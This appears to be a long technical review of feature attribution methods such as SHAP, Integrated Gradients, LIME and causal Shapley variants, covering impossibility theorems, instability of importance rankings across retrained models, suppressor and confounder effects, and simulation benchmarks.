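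The theorem shows that the scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not determine the model's local behaviour. Later papers sometimes misreport this result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as proof that no method can have a small set of desirable properties at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

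### Where the theorem does not apply

If the analyst knows that the model is linear, the scores are enough to work out the model's slope for each feature. Dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the slope, which is the same everywhere.

The theorem also does not apply to gradients when the change is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any model with a gradient at the input, there is some neighbourhood of that input in which the gradient correctly separates features that affect the model's output from those that barely affect it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even in a tiny neighbourhood, because their scores still depend on predictions at a distant baseline. However, the neighbourhood in which the gradient works may be too small to help an applicant who is considering a real change in income.

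The proof covers the most common version of SHAP, which fills in unknown features while ignoring the known ones. The researchers expect a similar result for the version that takes the known features into account, but they have not proved it.

A more serious objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case. A test fails if it gets even one pair of models wrong, and ordinary training might never produce such a pair. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case calculation. They consider models of the form f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution, and explain the prediction at x = 1. The baseline values average zero, and their squares average between ½ and 1. At x = 1, the prediction rises with x whenever a is above ½, but the score is positive only if a is above a threshold of at least 2. The score therefore has the wrong sign for any a between ½ and 2,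 a range that includes about 29% of the models.

### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks that they had trained in the ordinary way. They used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three collections of small images, and trained ten networks on each. They then took 20 test cases per dataset and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. This gave them the right answers to two practical questions:

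- Would raising this feature produce a higher output, on average, than lowering it? An applicant seeking a better decision needs to know this.
- Does the output respond unusually strongly to this feature? An auditor needs to know this when checking whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

Using scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients to answer both questions worked little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing. The researchers suggest that networks trained on tables may be simple enough for a local slope to describe them well.

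The tabular results are stronger evidence than the image results because, for images, the researchers asked about single pixels but approximated SHAP by hiding blocks of pixels. The tabular networks were not designed to produce misleading scores, so the failures also occur outside the contrived models in the proof.

### Asking the model directly

An analyst can find out whether a raise would help the applicant by changing the income to 0.7 and running the model again. One such run is enough for any of the four models in the table above. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then querying the model as many times as needed to answer it.

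The number of queries needed depends on how fast the model's output can change. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the question is whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can raise the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must be above its starting value over at least a fifth of that range. Eleven random queries would therefore detect the effect more than 90% of the time, with no false positives.

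Answering questions about many features at once takes many more queries. For ten features changing together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 queries are needed for the same reliability. This estimate assumes that the effect does not lie at the edge of the tested range. If the effect appeared only in one corner, where all ten features were at their limits, the same reasoning would give a number about a thousand times larger.

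### High scores for features that a decision does not need

Other proofs compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) study models whose inputs and output are all either 0 or 1. They look for the smallest sets of features that, when held at their present values, keep the output the same whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

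One of their examples works like a fault alarm with a power switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds when the power is on and exactly two of the three sensors are lit. In the case being explained, the power is on and all three sensors are lit, so the alarm is silent. The three lit sensors guarantee silence whether the power is on or off, and no set of inputs that omits a sensor guarantees it. The power switch is therefore irrelevant by this definition.

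If all 16 combinations of inputs are equally likely, the Shapley value of the power switch is +0.172, while each sensor gets −0.120. The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest score. The order of arrival shows why:

| When the power switch arrives | What it adds to the chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Before all the sensors | 0.1875 |
| After one sensor | 0.25 |
| After two sensors | 0.25 |
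| After all three sensors | 0 |

The switch adds nothing once all the sensors are known, and the logical definition applies only to that case. The Shapley value averages over all four positions.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features above a small minimum. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves the opposite failure is also possible, because for any odd number of features from three upwards there is a function for which a relevant feature gets a score of zero.

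These proofs do not show how common the problem is. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) checks every such function with four inputs and reports that for 61.75% of them, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. These are the functions for which one defence considered in the paper fails, namely that a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature is harmless as long as it is the smallest score. Complete reversals, in which every irrelevant feature outscores every relevant one, are far rarer, with just over 1,500 among more than a million combinations of function and input.

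A better defence is that the two approaches suit different questions. Turning on the power makes an alarm more likely when the state of the sensors is unknown, and the positive score reflects this. An engineer who wants to know why the alarm is currently silent needs the logical explanation. The results are therefore a strong argument against using a Shapley ranking to decide which facts a particular decision depended on, and a weaker argument against using Shapley values to divide up a prediction. The counts also treat all inputs as equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

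### Rankings that change after retraining

Direct queries and logical explanations both describe one model. A company that retrains its model may find that the answers have changed, even if the new model is just as accurate. Caraker and colleagues prove a limit on rankings in this situation. They define three properties that an analyst might want:

- Faithful: if one feature scores higher than another in a model, it also ranks higher.
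- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Full: the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties. The paper's word for this is "complete", but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the prediction.

Suppose that income scores higher than savings in one trained model and lower in another. A full ranking has to place one above the other, say income above savings. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for the second model, where savings score higher, so it is not faithful to that model. No ranking can therefore be full, stable and faithful to both models.

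The proof is only a few lines long, and the researchers checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. It applies to any kind of importance score. It requires only a pair of models that rank two features differently, so its practical importance depends on how often training produces such pairs.

Caraker and colleagues answer this with an argument from symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores swapped. If training involves some randomness and does not favour either feature, each will score higher half the time, so their ranking in any one model is due to chance.

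Strong correlation alone does not cause this. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell size called "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models. In a set of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions as length of credit history, and their order was stable.

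Correlation makes it harder to separate features whose effects differ slightly. In one set of simulations with effects that differed by 0.2, the features' order never flipped at a correlation of 0.5 but flipped half the time at 0.95. The evidence is less clear at a correlation of 0.9, where the paper reports that the order flipped 48% of the time in one set of simulations and never in another.

### How far the scores can drift apart

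In a boosted tree model, the program builds trees one at a time, and each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If two features carry much the same information, the one that the first tree happens to use takes the shared part. The other can contribute only what is left, which is a fraction 1 − ρ² of its variance, where ρ is the correlation between them. Caraker and colleagues assume that the trees then use each feature in proportion to what it has to offer, and derive

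score of the feature used first ÷ score of the other = 1/(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. A random choice at the start of training could therefore make a feature look five times as important as its near-duplicate.

Real models did not follow the formula closely. At this correlation, the ratio between the number of times trees split on each feature was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives a ratio of 1.1, but the measured ratios were between 1.2 and 2.2. Lean confirms that the formula follows from the assumptions, but it cannot confirm that boosted trees satisfy them. The formula gives a reason to expect lopsided scores, but it is not a reliable estimate of how lopsided they will be.

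Other models divide importance differently between two near-duplicate features. Lasso, a regression method that drops weak features, may keep one and give the other a score of zero. Random forests train their trees separately, so the two scores should get closer as the number of trees grows. Their order may still be arbitrary, but it is less likely to mislead anyone when the scores are nearly equal.

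### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

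The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, even if that pair is near the bottom of the list. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and any one of them is enough for it to count. The paper's introduction wrongly presents the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes after retraining. The researchers call 68% a conservative estimate because training 20 models often fails to reveal a pair that is only slightly unstable. But in a large dataset, some stable pairs will cross the 10% threshold by chance, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

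In their closer study of the breast cancer data, 162 of 435 pairs of features (37%) were unstable when both the training and test cases changed from run to run. When only the seed changed, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees, with 87% of pairs unstable. Sampling error in KernelSHAP explains little of this, since only 11% of pairs were unstable when the explanation of a single network was repeated.

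A company can hide the problem by fixing every source of randomness. Boosted trees that used all the rows and columns at every step were identical for every seed, so the ranking looks stable until someone adds new data.

### Averaging many models and reporting ties

Since no ranking can have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up fullness. Their method, DASH, trains about 25 models with different seeds, averages each feature's SHAP importance across them, and reports a tie where the data cannot separate two features. The test for a tie compares the average difference between two features' scores with its uncertainty:

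Z = |average difference| ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √M)

Here M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, the two features share a rank.

In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced how often pairs changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%. Averaging helped much less with the two measures of cell size in the breast cancer data, whose order still changed 29.8% of the time with 25 models, down from 44.8% with one. The paper reports no changes with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so there was only one possible average. By their formula, this pair needs about 120 models to reduce the rate to 5%.

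That formula gives the required number of models as 2.71 × σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average difference between the two scores and σ is its standard deviation from model to model. An analyst can estimate both from five models and train more only if some pairs remain in doubt. The researchers estimate this would take about 12 models on average. The computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of models, which is a minor concern for a small table of customers but a major one for a large neural network.

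The average also shows what the training procedure tends to rely on, and no individual model has to match it. In a simulation of 6,602 rejected loan applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason for the rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender had used. Averaging gives each applicant one main reason, but it may not be the main reason for the model that made the decision. A tie between two genes is less of a problem for a biologist choosing which to study, because it is a reason to test both.

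## When an importance score can be read as a cause

Averaging many models makes a ranking more stable, but all of those models learn from the same records, so they can all rely on a feature that has no effect on the outcome. To tell whether a high-scoring feature is a cause, an analyst also needs to know how the features and the outcome came to be related. Small examples with a suppressor, a duplicate, a confounder and a mediator show why.

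### Features that cancel noise

Suppose that an outcome Z is +1 or −1 depending on a coin flip, and that background noise D is +1 or −1 depending on another. One sensor records X₁ = Z + D and a second records only the noise, X₂ = D. The best model is

f = X₁ − X₂

which recovers Z exactly, although X₂ is unrelated to Z. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a more general version of this setup to derive what the popular methods return.

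When Z is +1 and D is −1, the sensors read 0 and −1, and the model outputs 0 − (−1) = 1. Both sensors average zero, so SHAP gives X₁ a score of 0 and X₂ a score of 1, attributing the whole prediction to the feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Permutation importance is less extreme but still misleading. Shuffling X₁ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4 and shuffling X₂ raises it to 2, so X₂ looks half as important as X₁, even though only X₁ is informative.

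These scores are faithful to the model, because editing the second reading before it reaches the model will change the output. But a real change in the noise would leave the output the same, because both sensors would pick it up and the model would subtract it.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model would use age to adjust the reading, and age would get a substantial importance score. From that score, a doctor might wrongly conclude that older patients are at greater risk, or an auditor that the model treats them as riskier.

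Haufe and colleagues propose that attribution methods should, at minimum, count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. They argue that nobody can use a method's scores to make discoveries or choose what to change unless the method meets this requirement. Wilming and colleagues found a few methods that meet it in their example. One compares the model's average output across real cases with different values of the feature. The average output is 0 whether D is +1 or −1, so X₂ gets no importance.

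Testing features one at a time can also miss real causes. Ewald and colleagues point to outcomes that depend on whether two features differ. For example, a staircase lamp with a switch at each end of the stairs is on when exactly one switch is up. If both switches are set at random, knowing the position of one doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, although both control it.

A suppressor's score can also suggest an effect in a particular direction. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test, 15% of whom have diabetes:

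glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Here diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. By this formula, a patient with a glucose reading of 130 has an 87% chance of diabetes after eating 40 units of carbohydrate, but only a 1% chance after eating 80, because the larger breakfast is enough to explain the high reading. Shapley values therefore make carbohydrate appear to lower the risk of diabetes, although the two are unrelated in the simulation.

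A collider is a variable with two or more causes. Glucose is a collider because both breakfast and diabetes affect it. Knowing a collider's value makes each of its causes informative about the others, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The first sensor in the earlier example is also a collider, because both the outcome and the noise affect it.

### Two features with the same values

Researchers disagree about whether a feature the model never uses should get a score. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the problem with two features that are always equal, each 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The model uses only the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

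The scores depend on the value function, for which there are two main candidates:

- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The unknown features take values from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The unknown features take values only from cases that match the known ones.

When both features are 1, the two rules give:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
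|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values (first, second) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The rules differ only when the second feature is known and the first is not. Under the conditional rule, knowing the second feature reveals the first, so the second gets half the credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two rules agree only when the features are independent.

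Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but used the marginal one as an approximation because it is much easier to calculate. Aas, Jullum and Løland then developed better approximations of the conditional rule. Janzing and colleagues argue that this made SHAP worse, because the marginal rule was already correct. A model is a program whose inputs cause its output, so to find out what one input does, an analyst should set it to a chosen value and let the other inputs vary as usual. The marginal rule does this. Under the conditional rule, a feature can get a nonzero score even if the model doesn't use it.

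Janzing and colleagues also tested both rules on linear models and found larger errors with the conditional rule. However, they defined the correct score as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The test could not have favoured the conditional rule, so the case for the marginal rule depends on the argument about inputs and outputs.

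The main objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the model on impossible cases, such as a first feature of 1 with a second feature of 0. The training data doesn't constrain the model's output in such cases. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model received two nearly identical features that were unrelated to the outcome, and it learned the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. These terms cancel out in real cases but not when one feature is shuffled, so both features appeared relevant under permutation importance. For a case where both features were 1 and their averages were 0, marginal SHAP would give them scores of +0.36 and −0.36, while the conditional scores would be close to zero.

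Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional rules depends on the purpose, and they illustrate this with the loan applicant and the cancer biologist from the opening section. The applicant needs the marginal rule, because only features that the model uses can change its decision. The conditional rule suits the biologist better, because it spreads credit across correlated genes regardless of which one the model uses.

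The marginal and conditional rules suit different purposes, but neither identifies causes in the world. Suppose that an engine fault always turns on a warning light and later causes a breakdown, and that a model predicts breakdowns from the light alone. The marginal rule gives all the credit to the light, and the conditional rule splits it evenly between the light and the fault. Repairing the fault would prevent the breakdown, but removing the bulb would not. The conditional rule does not solve the suppressor problem either, since it gives each sensor in the two-sensor example a score of 0.5.

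### Confounders and mediators

The renewal simulation by Dillon and colleagues combines several of these causal arrangements. They compared each feature's SHAP scores with its true effect and also tried double machine learning, a method for estimating causal effects from observational records.

| Feature | Relation to renewal | True effect | SHAP scores | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
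| Regional economy | Independent of the other causes | Positive | Positive | Not needed |
| Advertising | Shares two measured causes with renewal | None | Positive | No evidence of an effect (p = 0.85) |
| Discount | Depends on the customer's need for the product, which nobody measured | Small, positive | Negative | Large, negative |
| Sales calls | Work partly through later contact | Positive | Positive but too small | Direct effect only, if the analyst controls for later contact |

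SHAP correctly captures the economy's effect on renewal because the economy varies independently of both the other features and the hidden causes of renewal. Dillon and colleagues note that features of interest are rarely this independent unless someone has run an experiment.

Advertising is a case of measured confounding. The firm in the simulation spends more on customers who use the product heavily or had a recent upgrade, and both groups would renew more often even without the advertising. The model was designed to be simple, so it used advertising as a summary of the two real causes. This error is harder to notice than the one about bug reports, because a manager would expect advertising to work.

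Sales calls affect renewal partly through a mediator, later contact. In the simulation's formula, one call adds 0.005 to a renewal index directly, 0.015 by leading to another contact, and about 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. To keep the 0.015 from being attributed to later contact, Dillon and colleagues fitted a separate model with sales calls as its only feature, and its scores were closer to the true effect.

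Double machine learning has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature of interest, such as the discount, from its possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders.
3. Test whether the errors of the first model predict the errors of the second.

The invented table of 200 customers in the opening section shows why this works. Among keen customers, 20% got a discount and 91% renewed, so the predictions for each of them are 0.2 and 0.91. For those who got a discount, the average errors (actual minus predicted) are 0.8 for the discount and 0.04 for renewal, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.05. For those who didn't, the errors are −0.2 and −0.01, which also gives 0.05. The lukewarm customers give the same ratio, so the method recovers the true effect of five percentage points.

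If nobody had recorded keenness, one model would predict a 50% chance of a discount for every customer, and the other would predict a 67.5% chance of renewal. Customers with a discount would then have errors of 0.5 for the discount and −0.125 for renewal, and the estimated effect would be −25 percentage points. Double machine learning failed for the same reason in Dillon and colleagues' simulation, where it estimated that discounts strongly reduce renewal.

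The method requires the analyst to measure every confounder and leave out anything the feature of interest affects, but it does not require a full map of causes. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* used it to get the correct sign from real sales data.

When it is unclear whether to control for a feature, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to do so, because controlling usually does no worse than hide part of a real effect. The breakfast example is an exception, because controlling for glucose makes carbohydrate look protective when it is not.

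If important confounders remain hidden, the analyst needs some source of randomness. A full experiment is best, but Dillon and colleagues list partial substitutes. A firm could e-mail a randomly chosen group of customers to encourage them to try a feature, introduce a change at different times for different groups, or compare customers just above and below the spending threshold for an offer.

### Shapley values that use a causal graph

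A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Several versions of the Shapley value use one to divide credit among features.

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed in 2020, drop the rule that interchangeable features must get equal scores. They average only over orders in which causes are added before their effects. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues also proposed in 2020, average over every order but change the value function, so that when the analyst sets the known features, the features that depend on them in the causal graph change too.

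Applied to the two identical features, with both equal to 1 and a model that reads only the first, these methods give:

| Assumed graph | Asymmetric (first, second) | Causal (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| First causes second | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Second causes first | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| A third factor causes both | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) |

The model and the data are the same in every row, so no amount of data on these two features could show which row is right. The analyst has to learn that from another source. According to *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), asymmetric Shapley values can work with a partial list of which features come before which, while causal Shapley values need the complete causal graph.

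Both methods still explain the model's prediction rather than the outcome. Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values also show carbohydrate lowering the risk of diabetes. If two patients have the same glucose reading, the model predicts a lower risk for the one who ate more carbohydrate, and the causal graph doesn't change that prediction.

Their own method, cc-Shapley, explains the outcome directly. It treats the feature under study differently from the other features, which form its context. The method observes the feature but intervenes on the context:

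contribution of X in context S = E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Setting a patient's glucose level by hand would give no information about whether the patient has diabetes, so carbohydrate no longer has a false association with diabetes and scores zero. In a second simulation, ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, because the model also includes two blood sugar measures that depend on both body mass index and diabetes. The cc-Shapley values show a high body mass index raising the risk, which agrees with medical research.

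A high cc-Shapley value does not mean that changing the feature would improve the outcome. Glucose scores highly in the breakfast example because diabetes raises it, but lowering a patient's glucose in that simulation would not cure the disease. A related method, do-Shapley, intervenes on the feature under study as well, and gives every feature a score of zero. Martin and Haufe treat this as a limitation, since the method is not designed for features that are effects of the outcome. But zero is the right score for someone choosing a treatment, because neither feature causes diabetes in the simulation.

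The cc-Shapley method requires the full graph, including the outcome, and assumes no hidden confounders. It also requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a context, so the basic version is practical only for a few features.

### Learning the graph from data

Few analysts have a complete causal graph. Ng and colleagues' method, Causal SHAP, tries to learn one from the data before calculating the scores.

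It starts with the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The algorithm links every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either on their own or after accounting for other variables. It then orients some of the remaining links by finding colliders. If A and B are unrelated but become related once C is known, C is a collider, and the arrows must run from A and B to C. Other links stay without a direction because different graphs can produce the same pattern of independence. For example, the pattern is the same whether A causes B and B causes C, or B causes both A and C.

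A second algorithm, IDA, uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow in the graphs that remain possible. Causal SHAP multiplies the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome, then adds the products. In one of its simulations, each point of diet score adds 0.4 to body mass index, and each point of body mass index adds 1.5 to cardiovascular risk, so the total effect of diet is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The method then weights each feature's Shapley value by the size of its total effect and rescales the results to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

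In another simulation, smoking and stress cause both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, while coffee has no effect on the risk. For the case that the paper reports:

| Feature | SHAP without coffee as an input | KernelSHAP | Causal SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 3.24 | 5.35 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Coffee | – | 1.95 | 0 |

Causal SHAP comes much closer than KernelSHAP to the benchmark in the first column, which shows SHAP's values when researchers who know the true graph remove coffee from the model. The figures that the paper labels as root mean squared errors are actually sums of squared errors for smoking and stress, so they understate the typical error of Causal SHAP and overstate that of KernelSHAP. The correct values are about 0.09 for Causal SHAP and 1.4 for KernelSHAP, which is still a large difference.

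In the harder cardiovascular simulation, sleep should have scored 3.64, but Causal SHAP gave it 2.24 and KernelSHAP gave it 0.32. The comparison leaves out body mass index, the only feature that directly causes the risk.

Tests on real medical data are less informative. Ng and colleagues added features to a model one at a time, in the order each method ranked them, and measured how well the model predicted. On data about irritable bowel syndrome, the average AUC was 0.859 for Causal SHAP and 0.855 for KernelSHAP. On colorectal cancer data, the averages were 0.627 and 0.626. The scores varied by about 0.02 between runs, far more than the gap between the methods. The test also favors features that predict well, whether or not they cause the outcome.

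Even when its graph is correct, Causal SHAP can mislead an auditor who wants to know which features a model uses. It gives coffee a score of zero because coffee has no path to lung cancer in the graph, but coffee's high KernelSHAP score suggests that the model relies on it.

The method also assumes that no hidden variables influence the data, and it models the relationships between features as linear. The PC algorithm further assumes that variables are independent only because the graph has no arrow between them, never because two effects cancel out. Exact duplicates can also make the algorithm delete the link from the real cause to the outcome, because each copy adds no information about the outcome once the other is known.

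In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) use a related algorithm, FCI, that allows for hidden confounders. Its graph can show that two variables share a hidden cause, or leave their relationship undecided. They use it to explain image models through features that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, instead of single pixels. An analyst who chooses these features can easily leave out an important one, such as the lighting. Sani and colleagues show that when this happens, Janzing and colleagues' version of the Shapley value can be zero for a feature that affects the model's output.

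### What scores can establish without a graph

Importance scores can support claims about association without a causal graph. Ewald and colleagues worked out what a nonzero value means for each of several scores.

| Score that is not zero | Condition | What it establishes about the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Among cases with the same outcome, the feature is independent of the other features | It has an association with the outcome on its own |
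| Gain from a model with only this feature over a model with none | The models are the best possible | It has an association with the outcome on its own |
| Conditional permutation importance | None, if the shuffling keeps the feature's links with the others intact | It adds information beyond all the other features |
| LOCO, which retrains the model without the feature | The models are the best possible | It adds information beyond all the other features |
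| Conditional Shapley share of the model's accuracy | The model is the best possible | It adds information beyond some set of the other features, possibly an empty one |

The claims in the last column suit different needs. A doctor looking for blood markers related to a disease needs to know whether each marker, taken alone, is associated with it. A doctor deciding whether a test is worth its cost needs to know whether it adds information beyond the other tests. The claim in the last row is the weakest, and it is true of a suppressor such as the noise sensor.

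We can usually conclude less from a score of zero. If a feature makes the outcome more variable without changing its average, the best model for predicting the average doesn't use that feature, so all its permutation scores are zero even though it is associated with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues show that a zero rules out an association only if the model predicts the outcome's full probability distribution as well as possible, and some of the methods need further conditions.

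Moving from association to cause requires assumptions about the world, but not always a full graph. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study a simple score for features that are either 0 or 1. It is the average, over all cases, of

P(y | feature = 1, other features) − P(y | feature = 0, other features)

A feature with a nonzero score is provably a direct cause of the outcome if the model matches the true probabilities, the data includes every relevant variable, none of the features is an effect of the outcome, and every independence in the data reflects the causal graph. A zero score is weaker evidence that a feature is not a cause, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average. For example, when two switches control a staircase lamp, flipping one turns the lamp on half the time and off half the time, so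 its average effect is zero.

The third condition is often easy to check because an analyst needs to know only that each feature comes before the outcome, not how the features affect each other. For example, biologists know that gene activity leads to protein production even when they don't know how the genes influence one another. The breakfast data fails this condition because glucose is an effect of diabetes.

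The second condition is much harder to meet. If a direct cause is hidden, a feature that influences or reflects it can get a nonzero score in its place. A suppressor that cancels noise in such a feature can also get a nonzero score. A simple test can catch the suppressor because it has no association with the outcome on its own, but the test misses some other false positives. If a hidden cause leaves no trace in the measured features, Cheng and colleagues advise against any causal reading.

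It is reasonable to count a stand-in for a hidden cause as a correct finding when judging whether a model has learned something sensible. By this standard, bug reports are a correct finding in the renewal simulation because they reflect the customer's hidden need for the product, even though they do not affect renewal.

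## Simulated data with a known process

Real records don't show which features produced the outcome, so researchers often test explanations on data they simulate themselves. They choose a formula, draw random feature values, use the formula to produce outcomes, and train a model on the results without giving it the formula. Then they explain the model and compare the explanation with the formula to see whether the features with high scores are the ones that produced the outcomes.

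An explanation can differ from the known process because of an error in the model or in the attribution method. Scoring the explanation against the formula that generated the data reveals both kinds of error, while scoring it against the trained model's behaviour reveals only errors in the method.

### SHAP and LIME on 81 datasets

Wang and colleagues, whose literature review found many business papers treating scores as facts about the data, also ran a simulation to test whether that reading is safe. They generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases, one for every combination of four factors:

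| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of features | 10, 20 or 30 |
| Correlation between one pair of features | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Squared terms in the formula | 0, 5 or 10 |
| Interaction terms (products of two features) | 0, 5 or 10 |

The formula adds up all the terms, each with a random coefficient between −1 and 1. If the total plus a little noise is above zero, the outcome is yes. For each dataset, the researchers trained several kinds of model, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, on 80% of the cases and kept the best one.

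The researchers scored the explanations in two ways. One, the direction score, measures how often the explanation and the outcome move the same way. For SHAP, they took a case, moved one feature up or down by one, two or three standard deviations, and recalculated both the feature's SHAP value and the formula's output. The explanation passed if both rose or both fell. If the output barely changed, the explanation passed only if the SHAP value barely changed too. For LIME, they used the sign of the feature's coefficient. The score is the share of checks passed, averaged over the five features with the highest attributions.

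The strength score measures how closely two rankings of the features agree, one from the formula and one from the trained model. The researchers applied SHAP to the formula as if it were a model and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value. They did the same with the trained model, then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. To score LIME, they repeated these steps with LIME in place of SHAP.

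Both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. LIME's average direction score was at least 0.9 for all but the largest changes to a feature. But scores were much lower on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength score and LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5.

A direction score of 0.5 is about what an analyst would get by tossing a coin for each feature. A strength score of 0.5 is better than chance, because unrelated rankings have a correlation of 0, but a ranking with a serious mistake can score nearly that high. With ten features, moving the most important one to the bottom of the list and leaving the others in order gives a correlation of 0.45.

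An analyst usually has only one dataset, so good average performance is of little use without a way to tell whether that dataset is one of those with poor results.

### Accuracy, choice of model and correlation

Less accurate models gave worse explanations. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues trained twelve models with accuracies between 70% and 90%. SHAP's direction score rose by an average of 0.104 for each extra five percentage points of accuracy. This makes sense because a model that predicts badly hasn't learned the formula, so even a perfect description of the model won't reveal it.

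However, models with similarly high accuracy sometimes ranked the features differently. The researchers took the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy, and used SHAP to rank the features in each model. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature came first in one model and eleventh in another. They chose this dataset as an illustration, and such large gaps were unusual. On average, a feature's best and worst ranks differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20.

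The instability theorem of Caraker and colleagues implies that no full ranking can be faithful to both models. The simulation also shows that at most one of them can be right about where the feature ranks, and that their accuracy gives little help in choosing between them.

Of the four factors, correlation between features reduced the quality of the explanations the most, even though each dataset had only one correlated pair. Squared terms and interactions also made the explanations worse, while the number of features made almost no difference.

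In a third of the datasets, though, one feature in the pair was an exact copy of the other, so no method could work out the right answer from the data. Suppose the formula gives a feature a coefficient of 0.8 and its copy a coefficient of −0.5. Because the two always move together, only their combined effect of 0.3 can be estimated. A model that splits this evenly gives each feature 0.15, which is too small for the original and has the wrong sign for the copy. More data would not help, because coefficients of 0.3 and 0 would produce the same records. Some of the worst scores may therefore come from these datasets.

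Correlation between features also mattered in other simulations. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods on XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic datasets, and found that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) tests confidence intervals for importance scores against true values calculated from the known process. Intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91% to 96% of the time when the features were independent, but only 77% and 70% of the time for two strongly correlated features, so they understated the uncertainty in those scores.

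*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) simulated much more widespread correlation, with 50 features in ten groups of five. As the correlation within each group rose from 0 to 0.95, the rank correlation between a single well-tuned model's SHAP ranking and the true ranking fell only from 0.985 to 0.975.

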